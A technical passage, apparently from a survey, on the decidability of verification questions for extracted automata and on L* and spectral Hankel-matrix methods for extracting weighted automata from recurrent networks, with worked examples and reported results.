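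A WFA can encode Post's correspondence problem. If *a* stands for the digit 1 and *b* for the digit 2, each joined string is a number in base 3. Appending a string multiplies the number by a power of 3 and adds a constant, which a matrix can do. In the example, the first number goes from 1 to 16 and the second from 5 to 16. If *U* and *V* are the two numbers, products and differences of WFAs give another WFA that computes 1 − (*U* − *V*)². Since *U* and *V* are integers, this value is above 0 only when they are equal. After an adjustment to exclude the empty sequence, some string has a value above 0 exactly when the correspondence problem has a solution. An algorithm that decides whether any string's value exceeds a threshold would therefore solve Post's problem.

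Restricting the weights to probabilities doesn't by itself make the threshold question decidable. Paz's theorem already concerns probabilistic automata, which move at random as they read a given string and return the probability of ending in an accepting state. *Decision Questions for Probabilistic Automata on Small Alphabets* (2021) shows that the question is undecidable even with 25 states and two symbols. Decidability depends on how many accepting runs a string can have. In *When are Emptiness and Containment Decidable for Probabilistic Automata?*, Daviaud, Jurdziński and colleagues (2018) prove that the question is undecidable as soon as that number may grow linearly with the length of the string. It is decidable when the number has a fixed bound across all strings, as in a PDFA, where the bound is one.

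Questions are also easier to answer for automata that generate strings than for automata that evaluate them. In a generating automaton, the probabilities of all strings sum to 1, even if several paths produce the same string. In *Computing the Most Probable String with a Probabilistic Finite State Machine* (2013), de la Higuera and Oncina prove that a string of probability *p* has at most (*n* + 1)²/*p* symbols, where *n* is the number of states. With 10 states and a probability threshold of 0.01, a search can therefore stop at length 12,100. The search can still be slow because finding the most probable string is NP-hard, as they note in *Finding the Most Probable String and the Consensus String* (2011). Taking the string from the most probable single path is not a reliable shortcut, since it differed from the most probable string in 63% of their 464 test automata.

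The weights of extracted WFAs are estimates, so two of them will almost never be exactly equivalent. A more practical question is whether they ever differ by more than some tolerance, but this is a threshold question about their difference, which is undecidable for WFAs in general. Approximating the highest value doesn't avoid the problem, because no algorithm can separate probabilistic automata that exceed ½ + ε on some string from those that never exceed ½. Daviaud and colleagues cite this result before proving the problem decidable when the number of runs grows polynomially. If both automata generate probability distributions, the length bound makes a finite comparison possible, because a difference above ε requires one of them to give the string a probability above ε.

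Some safety questions about WFAs remain easy. A program can test whether a WFA gives every forbidden string weight 0 by multiplying its output by that of a DFA that returns 1 on forbidden strings and 0 on all others, then checking whether the product is always 0. It can also compute the total weight of the forbidden strings by solving linear equations, if the sum converges.

### Why two counters make everything undecidable

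Minsky proved that a machine with two counters can carry out any computation. A Turing machine's tape can be split at the reading head into two stacks, and each stack can be stored as a number. Pushing a digit multiplies the number by the base and adds the digit, and popping a digit divides the number by the base. A few counters can do this arithmetic.

Two counters can then replace any number of them. One counter holds 2ᵃ3ᵇ5ᶜ…, where *a*, *b*, *c*, … are the values to be stored, and the other is working space. If *a* = 2 and *b* = 1, the first counter holds 12. Adding 1 to *a* doubles it to 24, and *b* is zero only if the number is not divisible by 3. No algorithm can decide whether such a machine ever accepts, because it would also solve the halting problem, which Turing proved undecidable.

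The machines that correspond to saturated LSTMs take only one step per symbol, so they can't run a long computation on a short input, but they can check a log of a long computation. Each symbol of the log names an instruction of a two-counter program, such as "raise counter 1" or "counter 2 is zero, so go to line 7". A machine with two counters carries out each instruction as it reads it, and rejects if an instruction doesn't follow the program or a test result in the log is wrong. It therefore accepts at least one string exactly when the program halts. No algorithm can decide in general whether such a machine accepts anything, even though running it on a given string is easy.

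The other questions in that row are also undecidable. When no strings are allowed, safety is the same question as emptiness. Swapping the accepting and rejecting states gives a machine that accepts every string exactly when the program never halts, so coverage is undecidable. Equivalence and inclusion are undecidable because comparing the original machine with one that rejects everything amounts to testing emptiness.

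### What remains decidable with one stack

A context-free grammar has only one stack's worth of memory, which makes it easy to check whether its language is empty. A program first marks every variable that has a rule producing a string of terminal symbols. It then repeatedly marks any variable that has a rule whose variables are all marked, until it can mark no more. The language is empty exactly when the starting variable remains unmarked.

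The same test can check safety. Suppose a DFA accepts the forbidden strings. For every grammar variable X and every pair of DFA states *p* and *q*, the program creates a new variable [*p*, X, *q*], which generates the strings of X that take the DFA from *p* to *q*. The rule D → DD becomes [*p*, D, *q*] → [*p*, D, *r*][*r*, D, *q*] for every choice of states *p*, *q* and *r*, so a DFA with 10 states turns this one rule into 1,000. The new grammar generates exactly the forbidden strings that the old one generated, and marking shows whether there are any.

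Coverage depends on the strings that the grammar does *not* generate, and these may not form a context-free language. No algorithm can decide coverage for every grammar, which can be proved using the logs. An incorrect log breaks the program's order of instructions, misreports counter 1 or misreports counter 2. One counter is enough to detect each kind of error, so a context-free grammar can generate the logs with that error. Adding a rule that chooses among their starting variables combines the three grammars. The combined grammar generates every string exactly when no correct halting log exists, which is when the program never halts. An algorithm for coverage would therefore decide the halting problem. Equivalence and inclusion are undecidable for the same reason.

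Coverage of the required strings becomes decidable again when the pushdown automaton is deterministic. Such an automaton has a single run on each string, so its complement is also a deterministic pushdown automaton, though the construction must handle runs that continue without reading input. A program can intersect that complement with a DFA for the required strings and test whether the result is empty. Inclusion between two deterministic pushdown automata would require following two stacks at once, and it remains undecidable.

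Equivalence was the difficult case. A program can find any difference between two automata by trying all strings in order of length, but if they agree, the search never ends. Sénizergues provided a formal proof system in which every true equivalence has a finite proof. Searching for a difference and a proof in parallel must therefore eventually succeed, although this argument doesn't limit how long it takes. Stirling later found an explicit upper bound, but Böhm and colleagues described an enormous gap between it and the best lower bound known in 2013. For an analyst, the result matters more in principle than as a practical method.

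With a single counter, equivalence has a much better bound. Böhm and colleagues prove that if two deterministic one-counter automata differ, they differ on a string whose length is polynomial in their size. A nondeterministic program can guess this string one symbol at a time, storing only the two current states and the two counter values in binary. This takes logarithmic memory, so the problem is in NL.

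Checking whether two one-counter automata are equivalent takes polynomial time, but that can still be impractical. *Learning Real-Time One-Counter Automata Using Polynomially Many Queries* (Mathew, Penelle and Sreejith, 2024) gives a time on the order of *K*²⁶ for automata with *K* states that take one step per symbol. This falls to about *K*⁵ if the two automata must also have equal counter values after every string, and to about *K*³ if the input symbols alone determine the counter's moves. For 10 states, the three expressions are 10²⁶, 100,000 and 1,000. An analyst who can make the counter values match should therefore do so before testing equivalence.

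Inclusion is undecidable even with one counter. One deterministic one-counter automaton can accept the halting logs in which counter 1 is handled correctly, and another can do the same for counter 2, with both also checking the order of instructions. The program never halts if and only if the first automaton's language is included in the complement of the second's. Since a deterministic one-counter automaton also accepts that complement, an inclusion test would again solve the halting problem.

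### Why visible pushes and pops help

Two VPAs over the same division of the alphabet always push and pop at the same points in the input. One machine can therefore simulate both by storing pairs of stack symbols on a single stack. It accepts when both would, so the intersection is again a visibly pushdown language. General pushdown automata lack this property. One can recognize *aⁿbⁿcᵐ* by matching the first two blocks, and another can recognize *aᵐbⁿcⁿ* by matching the last two, but the intersection of these languages, *aⁿbⁿcⁿ*, isn't context-free.

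A nondeterministic VPA must be made deterministic before it is complemented, because swapping accepting and rejecting states works only when each string has one run. The deterministic version tracks the set of state pairs that could mark the start and end of the current stretch of input, which begins after the latest unmatched push. At the next push it stores this set on the stack, and at the matching pop it combines the stored set with the new one. An automaton with *n* states has *n*² pairs and so 2^(*n*²) possible sets, which is 512 for three states and about 10³⁰ for ten. *Visibly Recursive Automata* (Dubrulle, Bruyère and colleagues, 2026) lists running times of this form for coverage, equivalence and inclusion.

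Exponential running time can't be avoided entirely. In *Visibly Rational Expressions*, Bozzelli and Sánchez state that the three problems are EXPTIME-complete for VPAs and undecidable for general pushdown automata. But the exponential time comes from removing nondeterminism. If an extraction method already returns a deterministic VPA, complement and intersection take polynomial time, and all five questions have polynomial-time algorithms.

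Before comparing two extracted VPAs, an analyst must check that both label the same symbols as push, pop and neutral. In the inclusion argument for counters, the symbol determines what each automaton does to its counter, so both could be VPAs. But "raise counter 1" is a push for one automaton and neutral for the other, and that difference is enough to make it undecidable whether their intersection is empty.

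Kiefer and colleagues show that testing equivalence of VPAs with rational weights is as hard as testing whether two polynomials, given as arithmetic circuits, are identical. That problem has fast randomised algorithms but no known deterministic polynomial-time algorithm. For probabilistic context-free grammars, *On the Computation of Distances for Probabilistic Context-Free Grammars* (2014) concludes that no algorithm can compute the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two distributions. The divergence is finite only if the second grammar generates every string that the first does, so computing it would decide inclusion.

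### Restrictions that make several counters manageable

An analyst who needs several counters can still answer some questions by limiting how the machine uses them. One option is to allow zero tests only at the end of a run. Such a machine gets stuck if it tries to lower a counter that is already at zero, but its next step can't otherwise depend on whether a counter is zero. It therefore can't check that a counter recorded as empty in a log really is empty, so the undecidability argument fails.

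Such machines are equivalent to Petri nets, a common model of concurrent systems. Mayr (1981) and Kosaraju (1982) proved that an algorithm can decide whether they reach a given state with given counter values, so emptiness is decidable. Safety is decidable too, because combining the machine with a DFA adds only more states. In the worst case, the time and memory needed grow faster than any fixed tower of exponentials. If acceptance depends only on the final state and not on the counters, exponential memory is enough, by a result of Rackoff (1978).

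The other option is to limit reversals, the points at which a counter switches between rising and falling. Ibarra (1978) proved that if every counter makes at most a fixed number of reversals, emptiness is decidable even with zero tests. The run then splits into a bounded number of phases, and in each phase a counter moves in only one direction. The order of steps within a phase hardly matters, so the program can record how often each transition occurs and test whether a system of linear equations has a solution in whole numbers. The class of such deterministic machines is closed under complement and intersection, and all five questions are decidable for it.

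The language *aⁿbⁿcⁿdⁿ*, which Merrill showed a real-time counter automaton can recognise, satisfies both restrictions. Three counters compare neighbouring blocks, each rises once and falls once, and the only zero tests come at the end. Dyck-1 exceeds the limit on reversals because the string `()()()…` makes the counter reverse at every bracket. Nested input with an unlimited number of groups therefore needs a single counter or a visible stack.

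### The rule of choice

An analyst should choose the smallest class that captures the behaviour and keeps the required question decidable. These two conditions can conflict, and the specification often determines which takes priority.

Suppose a network has learned Dyck-1, and the analyst wants to know whether its extracted machine accepts only balanced strings. A one-counter automaton can recognise Dyck-1, but because the specification isn't regular, the analyst must test inclusion between two one-counter languages, which is undecidable in general. The question becomes decidable if each input symbol must determine how the counter moves. Dyck-1 meets this restriction, since `(` always raises the counter and `)` always lowers it. With several kinds of bracket, a visibly pushdown automaton (VPA) replaces the one-counter automaton.

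A context-free grammar is enough if the specification is regular and only forbids strings. Forcing the grammar into visibly pushdown form is unnecessary and might exclude part of what the network does. If the specification also lists strings that the machine must accept, the analyst needs a deterministic or visibly pushdown machine instead. Visibly pushdown models are well suited to structured data. *V-Star* (Jia and Tan, 2024) points out that visibly pushdown grammars can describe practical formats such as JSON and XML, but that the push and pop symbols are often tokens of several characters, which a person or program must first identify.

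For language models, a WFA is suitable for exact comparison and for computing total probabilities. Guaranteeing that no forbidden string has a probability above a threshold requires a PDFA, which may need many more states than a WFA or be unable to represent the distribution exactly.

A less expressive class of automaton can need a larger machine for the same language. Böhm and colleagues describe a regular language in which a block of *a*'s is followed by one of several symbols, and each symbol requires the number of *a*'s to be divisible by a different prime. For the primes up to 11, a DFA needs at least 2,310 states, one for each remainder after division by the product of the primes. A one-counter automaton needs only about 30, because it can count the *a*'s first and then check only the prime for the symbol that follows. If a counter automaton can answer the questions, it is easier to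 read.

The difficulty of minimising an extracted machine also depends on its class. DFAs and WFAs can be minimised in polynomial time. Mathew, Penelle and Sreejith (2025) note in *Learning Deterministic One-Counter Automata in Polynomial Time* that the problem is NP-complete for one-counter automata in which the input determines the moves. They show that a polynomial-time algorithm can still find a deterministic one-counter automaton at most polynomially larger than the smallest.

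Sometimes no class satisfies both conditions. The analyst can then limit the length of the strings, so that every question in the table can be answered by a finite check if the machine decides individual strings. Alternatively, the analyst can search without a length limit, which can find a violation but cannot prove that none exists.

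## Making a network answer membership and equivalence queries

A query-based learner needs a teacher, whichever class of automaton the analyst chooses. A network can answer membership queries but not equivalence queries, so extraction methods search for counterexamples instead and stop when they find none.

### Turning a language model into an acceptor

Under the usual rule, a language model accepts a string if it assigns every symbol, and the end marker after the last one, a probability of at least some threshold *t* given what came before. Hewitt and colleagues call the set of accepted strings the model's locally ε-truncated support, and Yellin and Weiss use the same rule to extract DFAs.

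A cut-off on the probability of the whole string accepts only finitely many strings, as the first section showed. It can also rank wrong strings above correct ones. Suppose a model has learned *aⁿbⁿ* well but gives each wrong continuation a probability of 0.01:

| Read so far | next *a* | next *b* | end |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| only *a*'s | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| *a*'s, then fewer *b*'s | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
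| *a*'s, then equally many *b*'s | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 |

The correct string *a¹⁰b¹⁰* has probability 0.98 × 0.5⁹ × 0.49 × 0.98⁹ × 0.98, or about 0.0008. The incorrect string *a* has probability 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.0098, about 13 times as much, so any cut-off on whole-string probability that accepts *a¹⁰b¹⁰* also accepts *a*. A threshold of 0.1 on each symbol's probability separates them, because the least probable symbol in *a¹⁰b¹⁰* has probability 0.49, while the end marker after *a* has probability 0.01.

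In Dyck-*k*, every prefix allows *k* + 1 continuations: the *k* opening brackets and either one closing bracket or, at depth 0, the end marker. At least one of them has a probability of 1/(*k* + 1) or less, so a threshold above this value rejects some correct strings. The limit is 1/3 for two kinds of bracket and about 0.008 for 128 kinds. A threshold of 0 accepts every string because softmax, the function that turns a network's scores into probabilities, never outputs 0, as Chen, Gilroy and colleagues (2017) note in *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers*. The runs on *aⁿbⁿ* and Dyck-3 described earlier used thresholds of 0.1 and 0.01. Because a different threshold can define a different language, the analyst should report the value and check whether nearby values give the same machine.

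An analyst who is extracting a weighted machine can skip this step, since the learner then asks for the probability itself.

### Why exact equivalence is out of reach

No algorithm can decide whether an idealised recurrent network is equivalent to a given automaton, even if the automaton has only one state. The proof uses Siegelmann and Sontag's (1995) result that a recurrent network can simulate any Turing machine. Chen and colleagues build a network whose alphabet has the single letter *a*, and which simulates one step of the Turing machine for each letter it reads. Until the machine halts, the network gives *a* and the end marker a probability of ½ each. If the machine halts after *T* steps, the probabilities after *T* letters are about 0.73 for the end marker and 0.27 for *a*.

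This network is equivalent to one that always outputs ½ and ½ if and only if the Turing machine never halts. An algorithm that decided whether two networks are equivalent would therefore solve the halting problem. *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Marzouk and de la Higuera, 2020) replaces the second network with a one-state PDFA that stops with probability ½. Equivalence between a network and either a PDFA or a WFA is therefore undecidable. No algorithm can compute a distance between them either, because the distance would be zero exactly when they are equivalent.

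The same network shows that the problem is no easier for acceptors. With a threshold of 0.3 per symbol, the network accepts every string of *a*'s if the Turing machine never halts, and rejects all strings longer than *T* if the machine halts. Deciding whether the network matches the one-state DFA that accepts everything would again solve the halting problem.

These proofs assume a single-layer network with rational weights, exact arithmetic and the ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with 0. On a real computer, finite precision makes equivalence decidable in principle, but the network has far too many states to search. Marzouk and de la Higuera leave open whether equivalence is still undecidable for networks with sigmoid or tanh activations, which LSTMs and GRUs use.

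Limiting the length of the strings makes the problem decidable but not easy. Marzouk and de la Higuera prove that checking agreement on all strings of up to *m* symbols is EXP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem solvable in exponential time. Exhaustive testing quickly becomes impractical as *m* grows. The four brackets of Dyck-2 form about 1.5 trillion strings of up to 20 symbols. Checking them all at a million per second would take 17 days, and checking all strings of up to 30 symbols would take nearly 49,000 years.

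Some questions become decidable if the network is consistent, meaning that the probabilities of all finite strings sum to 1. An algorithm can then decide whether any string's probability differs by more than *c* between the network and a probabilistic automaton. It checks strings one by one until their total probability exceeds 1 − *c* under both models. Each remaining string then has a probability below *c* under both, so its two probabilities cannot differ by more than *c*.

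This search may take an extremely long time. Chen and colleagues prove that no computable function of a consistent network's size bounds the length of its most probable string. They also prove that consistency is undecidable, and give a two-layer network that is inconsistent even though its training has converged.

Marzouk and de la Higuera extend one hardness result to LSTMs, GRUs and networks with finite precision. They show that it is NP-hard to decide whether the network and an automaton give any string up to a given length probabilities that differ by more than *c*. The network in their proof has no memory, and the difficulty comes from the automaton, in which a string can follow many paths. The proof therefore doesn't show that comparing a network with a PDFA is hard. Chen and colleagues prove a related result in which the difficulty comes from the network. They show that finding the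 most probable string of limited length is NP-complete for consistent networks.

### Testing with random strings

The usual substitute for an equivalence query is a test on random strings. The analyst chooses a distribution over strings, draws a sample and compares the network's outputs with those of the proposed machine. Any string on which they disagree is a counterexample. If there is none, the run ends with the machine accepted. The machine's error is the probability that it disagrees with the network on a string from this distribution.

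The sample must be large enough that a machine with an error above some tolerance ε rarely passes. One random string misses such an error with probability less than 1 − ε, so *n* independent strings all miss it with probability less than (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−ε*n*). A run may include many tests, and each one gives a bad machine another chance to pass. To keep the total chance of passing a bad machine at or below δ, the analyst can allow δ/2 for the first test, δ/4 for the second and δ/2ⁱ for the *i*-th, since these sum to at most δ. Setting e^(−ε*n*) equal to δ/2ⁱ and solving for *n* gives

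n(i) = (1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + i ln 2),

rounded up to a whole number. The proposed machines depend on earlier answers, but the bound still holds because each test draws new strings.

Da Silva and Yovine use this formula, though they sample trees rather than strings. With their main setting of ε = δ = 0.005, the first test needs 200 × (5.298 + 0.693) ≈ 1,199 samples and the tenth needs 2,446. The total for ten tests is at most about 18,200. Halving δ adds 139 samples to a test, while halving ε doubles the number of samples. For a transformer, where each query takes a lot of computation, they raised both values to 0.05, which reduces the formula's first test to 74 samples.

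The guarantee covers only the distribution that the analyst chose. If the test strings are 20 brackets long and drawn uniformly from the Dyck-2 alphabet, a DFA that rejects every string passes the first test against a perfect network about 98% of the time. This DFA is useless, but it doesn't violate the guarantee, because its error on that distribution is below 0.005.

Random sampling can also miss errors on long strings. *Analyzing Robustness of Angluin's L\* Algorithm in Presence of Noise* (Khmelnitsky, Haddad and colleagues, 2022) builds random strings by adding a letter with probability 0.99 at each step and otherwise stopping, so their average length is 99. Fewer than 0.5% of these strings have 528 or more symbols, so a machine could be wrong on all of them and still have an error below 0.005.

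If a time limit ends a run, the guarantee doesn't apply, because the last machine never passed a test. The analyst can still estimate that machine's error from a new sample. By a standard bound, estimating the error to within α with probability at least 1 − γ takes ln(2/γ)/(2α²) strings. For α = γ = 0.005, that is 119,830 strings, about a hundred times as many as the first test.

### Searching for better counterexamples

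Uniform random strings rarely contain deep nesting, so sampling from the network's own distribution may work better. Yellin and Weiss do this when an extraction stops too early, but they warn that the samples can be very long and make the next DFA grow by several steps at once. In one run on the Dyck-3 network, the first counterexample had 57 symbols, and L* was still processing it when the 400-second limit expired. With samples of at most 10 symbols, the same network yielded 23 successive DFAs.

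Access to the hidden states allows a more systematic search for counterexamples. Yellin and Weiss use an extraction method that divides the space of hidden vectors into a few regions and treats each region as a state, which gives a rough automaton for the network. A program explores this automaton alongside the DFA that L* proposes. When the two disagree on a string, the program runs the network on it. If the DFA is wrong, the string is a counterexample, and if the rough automaton is wrong, the program splits a region and continues. Other methods fit a regression on the hidden states to guide the search, or use A*, a standard pathfinding algorithm.

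The search ends when the DFA and the rough automaton agree, but both may still differ from the network. In some of Yellin and Weiss's runs, the two agreed too soon because neither accounted for long strings. If the rough automaton had only one state, Yellin and Weiss split the space along 10 hidden dimensions and started again.

### When the answers are noisy

L* treats every answer as correct, so a network's mistakes become part of the language it tries to learn. Khmelnitsky and colleagues tested how well a variant of L* copes with this. They generated random DFAs with up to about 50 states and corrupted their answers in one of three ways:

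- Flipping the answer for a random selection of strings.
- Changing random letters before the DFA reads the string.
- Accepting, in addition, every string for which a counter ends at zero or below. Each letter changes the counter by a fixed amount.

Repeating a query always gave the same answer, so the learner could not average the noise away. The runs used random tests with ε = δ = 0.005 and stopped after at most 250 rounds. The table shows how often the noisy answers and the learned DFA each differed from the original DFA, on average:

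| Noise | Noisy answers differ | Learned DFA differs |
|---|---|---|
| Flipped answers | 1% | 12.6% |
| Flipped answers | 0.25% | 0.33% |
| Flipped answers | 0.1% | 0.006% |
| Changed letters | 0.92% | 5.4% |
| Changed letters | 0.079% | 0.002% |
| Counter | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Counter | 0.079% | 0.11% |

L* removes random noise only when there is very little of it. The learned DFA was almost identical to the original when 0.1% of answers were flipped, but with 1% flipped, it disagreed with the original more than twelve times as often as the noisy answers did.

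L* did not remove the counter noise at any level tested. When the noisy answers differed on 0.079% of strings, counter noise left the learned DFA about 50 times as far from the original as changed letters did. At the highest level of counter noise, the learned DFA also described the noisy device poorly, disagreeing with it on 2.1% of strings, while the original DFA disagreed on 1.2%.

Khmelnitsky and colleagues conjecture that L* can handle small amounts of noise if the noise has no structure, and otherwise tries to learn the noise too. They support this by proving that randomly flipping answers almost surely produces a language that no program can list. This is because the chance that the flipped answers match any given language on the first *n* strings tends to zero as *n* grows, and there are only countably many programs. But the theorem holds at every flip rate, including the 1% at which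 L* fails, so it doesn't explain why the amount of noise matters.

A network's errors are probably closer to the counter noise, because they come from a fixed computation. An LSTM whose count drifts makes its mistakes on long strings, where the drift has built up, rather than at random. A per-symbol threshold can also add errors on long strings, if the probability of a correct symbol falls below *t* as strings get longer. L* is therefore unlikely to filter out a network's mistakes and recover the intended language.

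Longer test strings can make learning less accurate when the answers are noisy. With 0.15% of answers flipped, learning cut the error by more than half when the strings averaged 99 letters, but roughly doubled it when they averaged 999. Khmelnitsky and colleagues suggest that very short strings don't distinguish languages well and very long ones lead to overfitting.

Noise also makes the learned DFA larger. In an extended version of the study with the same title, Ye, Khmelnitsky and colleagues (2023) report that after 250 rounds the learned DFA had on average about twice as many states as the original. They therefore saved the current DFA every 10 rounds and, at the end, chose the smallest one that was nearly indistinguishable from the last. Where L* had reduced the noise, this made the DFA about a third smaller with little change in accuracy.

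## Extracting weighted automata by factoring a Hankel matrix

L* compares rows for equality, which works poorly when a network outputs probabilities, because two rows of estimated numbers almost never match exactly. The spectral method also uses a table of prefixes and suffixes, but it analyses the table with linear algebra and makes no equivalence queries. The analyst queries the network on a fixed set of strings, then factors the resulting matrix once to obtain a WFA.

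### The rank theorem

The table is a finite part of the Hankel matrix H of the function *f* that the network computes. Its rows are prefixes, its columns are suffixes, and the entry in row *p* and column *s* is f(ps), so one string can fill several cells. For example, f(ab) appears in row ε, column *ab*; row *a*, column *b*; and row *ab*, column ε.

The rank of H is the largest number of linearly independent rows. Carlyle and Paz (1971) and Fliess (1974) proved that a WFA can compute *f* if and only if H has finite rank, and that the rank then equals the number of states of the smallest such WFA.

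For one half of the proof, suppose a WFA with *n* states computes *f*. Then f(ps) is the dot product of two vectors of length *n*, the one the WFA reaches after reading *p* and the one obtained by applying the matrices of *s* to the final vector. H is therefore the product of a matrix with *n* columns and a matrix with *n* rows, so its rank is at most *n*.

For the other half, suppose H has rank *n*, and pick *n* prefixes with linearly independent rows. Appending a symbol *x* to one of these prefixes gives a prefix whose row must be a weighted sum of the chosen rows. Those weights form one row of the matrix for *x*. The chosen prefixes act like the access strings of L*, except that a symbol leads to a weighted mixture of states instead of a single state.

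L* stops only if H has finitely many different rows. The spectral method can handle infinitely many, as long as they lie in a finite-dimensional space. The first section showed that no WFA outputs 1 on Dyck-1 strings and 0 on all others, so Dyck-1 fails even this weaker condition.

### The spectral procedure

The method began as a way to learn WFAs from samples, with the entries of H estimated from string counts. Ayache, Eyraud and Goudian (2018), in *Explaining Black Boxes on Sequential Data using Weighted Automata*, fill the matrix by querying a trained network instead. Their procedure has four steps:

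1. Choose a finite set of prefixes and a finite set of suffixes, both containing ε. Together they are called the basis.
2. Query the network on every string *ps* to fill H, and on every string *pxs* to fill one further matrix Hₓ for each symbol *x*.
3. Compute the singular value decomposition H = UDVᵀ and keep only the *r* largest singular values, which gives Uᵣ, Dᵣ and Vᵣ.
4. Set P = UᵣDᵣ and S = Vᵣᵀ, and solve for the WFA:

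αᵀ = h(ε, ·) S⁺,  β = P⁺ h(·, ε),  Aₓ = P⁺ Hₓ S⁺

Here h(ε, ·) is the row of H for the empty prefix, h(·, ε) is the column for the empty suffix, and ⁺ is the pseudo-inverse, which extends the inverse to matrices that are not square. The decomposition writes H as a sum of rank-1 matrices ordered by singular value, largest first. Keeping the first *r* terms gives the closest matrix of rank *r* to H.

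The basis is complete if the finite block has the same rank as the whole Hankel matrix. If the basis is complete, the query answers are exact, and *r* equals that rank, then the WFA computes *f* on every string, including those the analyst never queried. The main difficulty is the number of cells to fill. With 1,000 prefixes, 1,000 suffixes and 10 symbols, the matrices have 11 million cells, though cells that share a string need only one query.

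### A two-state automaton that counts

Let f(w) be the number of *a*'s in *w* minus the number of *b*'s, and let both the prefixes and the suffixes be ε and *a*. The queries give

H = [[0, 1], [1, 2]],  H_a = [[1, 2], [2, 3]],  H_b = [[−1, 0], [0, 1]].

The bottom right entry of H_b, for example, is f(aba) = 1. H has determinant −1, so its rank is 2 and nothing needs to be truncated. Any factorisation of H will do, and the simplest takes P as the identity and S as H itself. The formula for each symbol then becomes Aₓ = HₓH⁻¹, with H⁻¹ = [[−2, 1], [1, 0]], and the result is

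A_a = [[0, 1], [−1, 2]],  A_b = [[2, −1], [1, 0]],  α = (1, 0),  β = (0, 1).

Reading *aa* takes the vector from (1, 0) through (0, 1) to (−1, 2), which gives the correct output, 2. Reading *ab* takes it from (1, 0) through (0, 1) back to (1, 0), which gives the correct output, 0. Any string with difference *d* leads to the vector (1 − *d*, *d*), so two states can keep an unbounded count.

This is the depth-counting WFA from the first section in different coordinates. A fixed invertible matrix converts that machine's vector, (1, *d*), into this one's. Every minimal WFA has infinitely many equivalent versions of this kind, and the singular value decomposition produces one of them. An analyst therefore shouldn't read meaning into a single state or weight of a spectrally extracted WFA.

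The strings of weight zero are those with equally many *a*'s and *b*'s. This language is not regular, since a DFA for it could be combined with a DFA for "*a*'s followed by *b*'s" to recognise *aⁿbⁿ*, which no DFA can do. As the first section noted, no VPA recognises it either. The drawback of this expressive power is that threshold questions about WFAs are undecidable in general.

### Choosing the basis and the number of states

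With a poor basis, the procedure can miss the function entirely. If the prefixes and suffixes are ε and *ab*, all four entries of H are 0 in the example above, and the procedure returns a WFA that outputs 0 on every string. Once the basis gives H its full rank, adding more strings doesn't raise the rank. For example, adding *b* to ε and *a* gives a new row, (−1, 0, −2), which is twice the row of ε minus the row of *a*, so the rank stays at 2. An analyst can enlarge the basis until the rank stops growing, but as with L*, a finite run can't prove that a larger basis wouldn't raise it again.

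Keeping too few singular values causes errors that grow with string length. The example's singular values are 2.41 and 0.41. Dropping the smaller one leaves a one-state WFA that multiplies its value by 1.71 for each *a* and by 0.29 for each *b*. It outputs 0.60 instead of 1 for *a*, and 74 instead of 10 for ten *a*'s.

Keeping too many singular values is also harmful, because the formula for Aₓ divides by them. If the network's outputs are off by about 0.001, the third singular value on the basis ε, *a*, *b* is about 0.001 when it should be 0. Computing a three-state WFA then divides errors of about 0.001 by a number of the same size, which fills part of its matrices with noise of order 1.

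### Results on recurrent networks

Ayache and colleagues tested the procedure on 48 synthetic problems from PAutomaC, a competition in learning probabilistic automata, and on two real datasets. The synthetic strings came from randomly generated machines with 6 to 73 states and alphabets of 4 to 23 symbols. The real data were English verbs as character sequences and fuel-consumption readings from trucks. For each problem they trained a network with two GRU layers, drew basis strings uniformly at random and extracted WFAs with 1 to 100 states.

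They measured the result by perplexity, which is lower for a model that predicts better. On the competition's test strings, the WFA predicted about as well as the network on almost every synthetic problem, with the ratio of the network's perplexity to the WFA's close to 1. The clear exceptions were problem 9, with a ratio of 0.37, and problem 18, with 0.75. A small WFA was often enough, and on problem 24 one with five states gave a ratio of 0.998.

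The results were less favourable on a second measure, NDCG, which compares how the two models rank the five most likely next symbols and equals 1 when the rankings agree. Of the 47 synthetic problems in the paper's table for the test strings, 28 scored above 0.9, but six scored below 0.6. Problem 34 had a perplexity ratio of 0.999 but an NDCG of only 0.57, so a WFA can match a network's overall predictive quality while often ranking the next symbols differently.

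Eyraud and Ayache (2021), in *Distillation of weighted automata from recurrent neural networks using a spectral approach*, extended the study to 62 datasets. They added 14 problems from SPiCe, a competition in next-symbol prediction that includes natural language, software and biological data. The networks had 400 units in each recurrent layer, and the basis ranged from 100 to 3,000 prefixes and as many suffixes. They also compared two sources of basis strings. The averages below are for the 48 PAutomaC problems, measured on strings that the networks generated:

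| Source of the basis | Prefixes on which the likeliest next symbol differs | NDCG |
|---|---|---|
| Uniformly random strings | 33.6% | 0.848 |
| Strings sampled from the network | 25.9% | 0.915 |

Sampling from the network helps because the basis then contains strings to which the network gives substantial probability. Larger bases generally helped too, but runs exhausted the available memory or time, and only three of the 14 SPiCe problems finished with 3,000 prefixes and suffixes.

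Results were much worse on the harder problems. On 13 of the 14 SPiCe problems, even the best WFA's prediction of the most likely next symbol differed from the network's more than half the time, and the average disagreement was 67%. These figures are somewhat optimistic because each comes from the best of many settings, chosen using the same strings on which it was scored.

Eyraud and Ayache compared the WFAs with *n*-grams, simple models that predict the next symbol from the last few. They trained the *n*-grams on samples from each network totalling 10 million symbols. On the PAutomaC problems, the two performed about equally well. The WFA had the better NDCG on 28 of the 48 problems but matched the network's top symbol more often on only 23. On SPiCe, the WFAs generally did worse than the *n*-grams, especially with large alphabets.

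The best WFAs had about 175 states on average. With four symbols, a WFA of this size has about 123,000 parameters, compared with 2 million in the network's recurrent layers. For many problems, the singular values fell quickly and then levelled off near zero, which suggests a natural choice for the number of states. Eyraud and Ayache consider the scores with that many states close to the best. Their PAutomaC results only partly support this, because the median loss in NDCG was 0.04 but disagreement on the top symbol rose by a median of 12 percentage points. On problem 47, the NDCG fell by 0.52.

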